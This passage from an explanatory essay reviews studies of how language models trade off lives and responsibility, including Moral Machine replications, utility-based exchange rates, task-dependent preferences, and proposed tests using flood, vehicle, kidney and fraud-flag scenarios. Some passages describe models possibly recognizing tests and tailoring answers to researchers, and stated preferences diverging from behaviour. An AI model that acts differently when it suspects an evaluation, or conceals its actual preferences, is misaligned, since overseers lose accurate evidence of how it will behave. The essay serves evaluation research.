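| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 (70B) | 0.5 | 75% |
| Gemma models | About 0 | 50% |

Many of these models favored lawful pedestrians more consistently than people did, and GPT-3.5 lost the preference entirely in an update. A company whose product used one version could have changed whom the product protects just by installing the next.

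Like the AMCEs of human visitors, these figures are not exchange rates, and GPT-4o could have reached 0.8 largely by using legality as a tie-breaker. Their reliability also depends on the question format. Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's original scenarios distributed most attributes unevenly between the two options, so a model that always picked "Case 1" would appear to have moral preferences. Legality was an exception, which makes these results more credible than those for age or gender. But Oh and Demberg did not include legality when they tested how well individual preferences survived rewording.

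Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger models were closer to human preferences, but the gains from size were small. The distance from human preferences scaled with model size to the power of −0.10, so it was about 21 percent smaller for a model ten times larger, and halving it would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the small ones.

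This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the model's AMCEs and those of human visitors. Because it combines all nine attributes, it can mislead anyone interested in only one. Suppose the human AMCE for legality is 0.35 and two models match people exactly on the other eight attributes. One model ignores legality and has a distance of 0.35. The other has a legality AMCE of 0.8 and a distance of 0.45, so the model with no preference for rule-followers is rated as more human. Takemoto publishes each model's value for legality in a separate data table, which is the right source for testing this preference.

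Almost all the models in that study came out in 2024 or 2025. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded scenarios, which suggests that they are much steadier than the models Oh and Demberg tested. Having the models reason before answering changed 1 to 9 percent of verdicts. But on the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed, their agreement was close to chance, so the choice of model matters most in the hard cases.

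A model's verdicts can stay the same even if its exchange rate changes slightly, because a small change would show up only in questions with numbers near its switch point.

### Whether exchange rates are stable

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, developed a more general way to measure exchange rates from a model's choices. They repeatedly showed models two outcomes and asked which state of the world they would prefer. They then assigned each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), choosing the values that best predicted the answers through

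P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The spread allows for a model that sometimes answers the same question differently.

"Utility Engineering" compares lives by varying the number N of people in each group and fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the model's preferences. The exchange rate between two groups comes from the numbers of people at which their curves have equal values. This rate is inferred without asking the model for it, so it can contradict the model's stated views. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

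The same method would work for pedestrians. Suppose a model's utility for saving N rule-followers is 2 ln N + 2.2, and for saving N rule-breakers it is 2 ln N. One rule-follower is then worth three rule-breakers, and the rate is the same for groups of any size. If the utility for saving N rule-breakers is 1.5 ln N instead, one rule-follower is worth 4.3 rule-breakers, but ten rule-followers are worth about 93. A single exchange rate describes the model only if both utility curves have the same slope in ln N.

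Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences, and that these largely survived translation, rephrasing and the addition of unrelated text. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, argue that those checks left out a more important factor, the model's task. They asked five models to make the same kinds of choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across these settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. Earlier studies had shown that telling a model to play a persona shifts its values, but these models were not told to play one.

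The 2.47 figure is only indirectly about lives. It compares the largest and smallest of five values, while two settings typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Trhlik and colleagues also define an exchange rate as the ratio of two fitted utilities, which can change sharply when one of them is close to zero. Mazeika and colleagues instead look for the numbers of lives at which two utilities are equal. But the model's rankings of outcomes within the human life category also changed between tasks, and that result does not depend on the definition of the exchange rate.

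The two findings are compatible because a model can keep its preferences when someone rephrases a question and still change them when it is given a different task. If a rate of 3 shifted by a factor of 1.55 in either direction, it would lie between about 1.9 and 4.7. The recommendation in the sidewalk case changes at 2.5, so the same model could recommend swerving in one application and staying in lane in another. A developer should therefore measure the exchange rate in the application where the model will work. Trhlik and colleagues found that answers to questions with no surrounding task were often among the most unusual, so such questions are not a neutral substitute.

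### From answers to actions

A model's answers to questions about lives may also be a poor guide to what it does. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles models state with their choices in more concrete versions of the same problem. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferences affect a model's work. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, with the promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high in forced choices and others low.

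Highly ranked outcomes did not improve the models' work. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for those outcomes 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better, because judges preferred their work 76.8 percent of the time when the models were urged to try hard. The models also did worse work when the outcome was harmful.

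This is good evidence against treating a model's rankings as goals it will strive for. It is weaker evidence about how a model would decide whom to rescue, since the preference could affect that decision without motivating extra effort. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time.

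A better test gives the model a job and records what it does. For example, a tester could have a model send out rescue boats in a simulated flood, with maps, messages and dozens of routine calls. In one run, the notes on a caller mention that she ignored an evacuation order. In another, they mention instead that she lives outside the evacuation zone. The tester keeps everything else the same and records which house the boat reaches first. The tester never asks about responsibility, so the model isn't prompted to claim a commitment to equal treatment that it doesn't act on.

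This design also makes it harder for a model to recognize the test. The Moral Machine is famous, and any question about failed brakes and a crosswalk looks like an experiment. Takemoto points out that developers rarely disclose their training data, so nobody can tell whether a model has seen such scenarios. His random combinations of attributes make it unlikely that a model memorized particular answers, but it could still recognize the format and tailor its answers to what a researcher would want. A tester can measure part of this effect by presenting the same conflict both as an obvious dilemma and within a routine task. If the exchange rates differ, the one from the routine task is the better guide to how the model will behave in deployment.

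### Testing a vehicle in a simulator

Vehicle software can also detect tests. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. A regulator who tests how cars treat rule-breakers should therefore vary the scenes without notice and compare the simulator results with recordings from the road.

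The simulator should run the same planner the company uses in its cars. A cautious car will slow down near a crowd at a red signal and never reach the forced choice, so some tests have to start with the car already too close to stop. Others should start earlier to check whether the car avoids the dilemma, since that protects everyone better than resolving it correctly.

Since forced choices are rare, the tester should also measure small changes in speed and position. In one scene, the car passes between two pedestrians at opposite edges of its lane. In one version both are there lawfully, and in the other the person on the left has stepped out on red. If the car moves 20 centimeters to the left in the second version, it has shifted some of the risk onto the rule-breaker. The tester should then mirror the scene, in case the car tends to drift left anyway.

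The signal also affects the car's predictions, which complicates the test. Someone who has already stepped out on red may be more likely to keep walking, so the planner may give that person more room even if it discounts their safety. The two effects could cancel out and make a biased planner look neutral. To separate them, the tester needs access to the planner's predictions and has to keep them the same in both versions. A regulator who can observe only the car's movements can detect unequal treatment, but often cannot tell whether the planner is discounting someone's safety or predicting different behavior.

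### Patients and benefit claims

A preference learned from traffic cases may spread to other decisions, so tests should include cases that don't involve traffic. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 language models in 19 configurations on a choice between two patients who need the same kidney. One patient has no history of harmful behavior, while the other drank heavily, used drugs, smoked or ate badly. The models could give the kidney to either patient or choose at random.

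The models held patients almost exactly as responsible for their behavior as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale against 4.42 for people. But most people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful history, while the models usually chose at random. Reasoning for longer made most models hold patients more responsible and, if anything, made them more inclined to choose at random. The models' choices are close to American transplant guidance.

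In some of the vignettes, the patient also has an excuse, because they had no access to information about the risk or had received false information. When the patient could not have known, the models lowered their judgments of responsibility more than people did. If the models did let responsibility affect allocation, they would probably distinguish honest mistakes from recklessness, as liability requires.

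Models often spared lawful pedestrians, but they would not use conduct even to break a tie between patients. This could be because the studies used different models, because a drinker mainly harms himself, or because the Moral Machine doesn't offer the option to choose at random. Researchers could test the last explanation by adding a coin toss to the car dilemmas. They could also measure an exchange rate for patients by raising the benefit to the drinker until the model chooses him. For example, if the other patient would gain seven years from the kidney and the model chooses the drinker only once he would gain 14, the rate is 2. Repeating the test with two patients who both have an inherited disease would show how much of that rate is due to the drinking.

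Benefit claims add the problem that honest people can be suspected of fraud. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and its software flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones. It flags 180 dishonest claimants and 490 honest ones, so 73 percent of the flagged claimants followed the rules. The model being tested then has to decide whose payments to restore first before rent is due.

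A flag means a 27 percent chance of fraud, so a model that is supposed to discount people who cheat by 0.6 should reduce a flagged claimant's weight by only 0.6 × 0.27, or about 0.16. A model that treats every flag as proof will reduce it by the full 0.6, and most of the people who lose protection will be honest. The tester can give the model three files that differ only in whether the claimant has no flag, a flag, or a confirmed finding of fraud, and measure an exchange rate for each. Further versions can vary the reason for the flag, such as a reporting deadline missed while in hospital or an income the agency recorded incorrectly.
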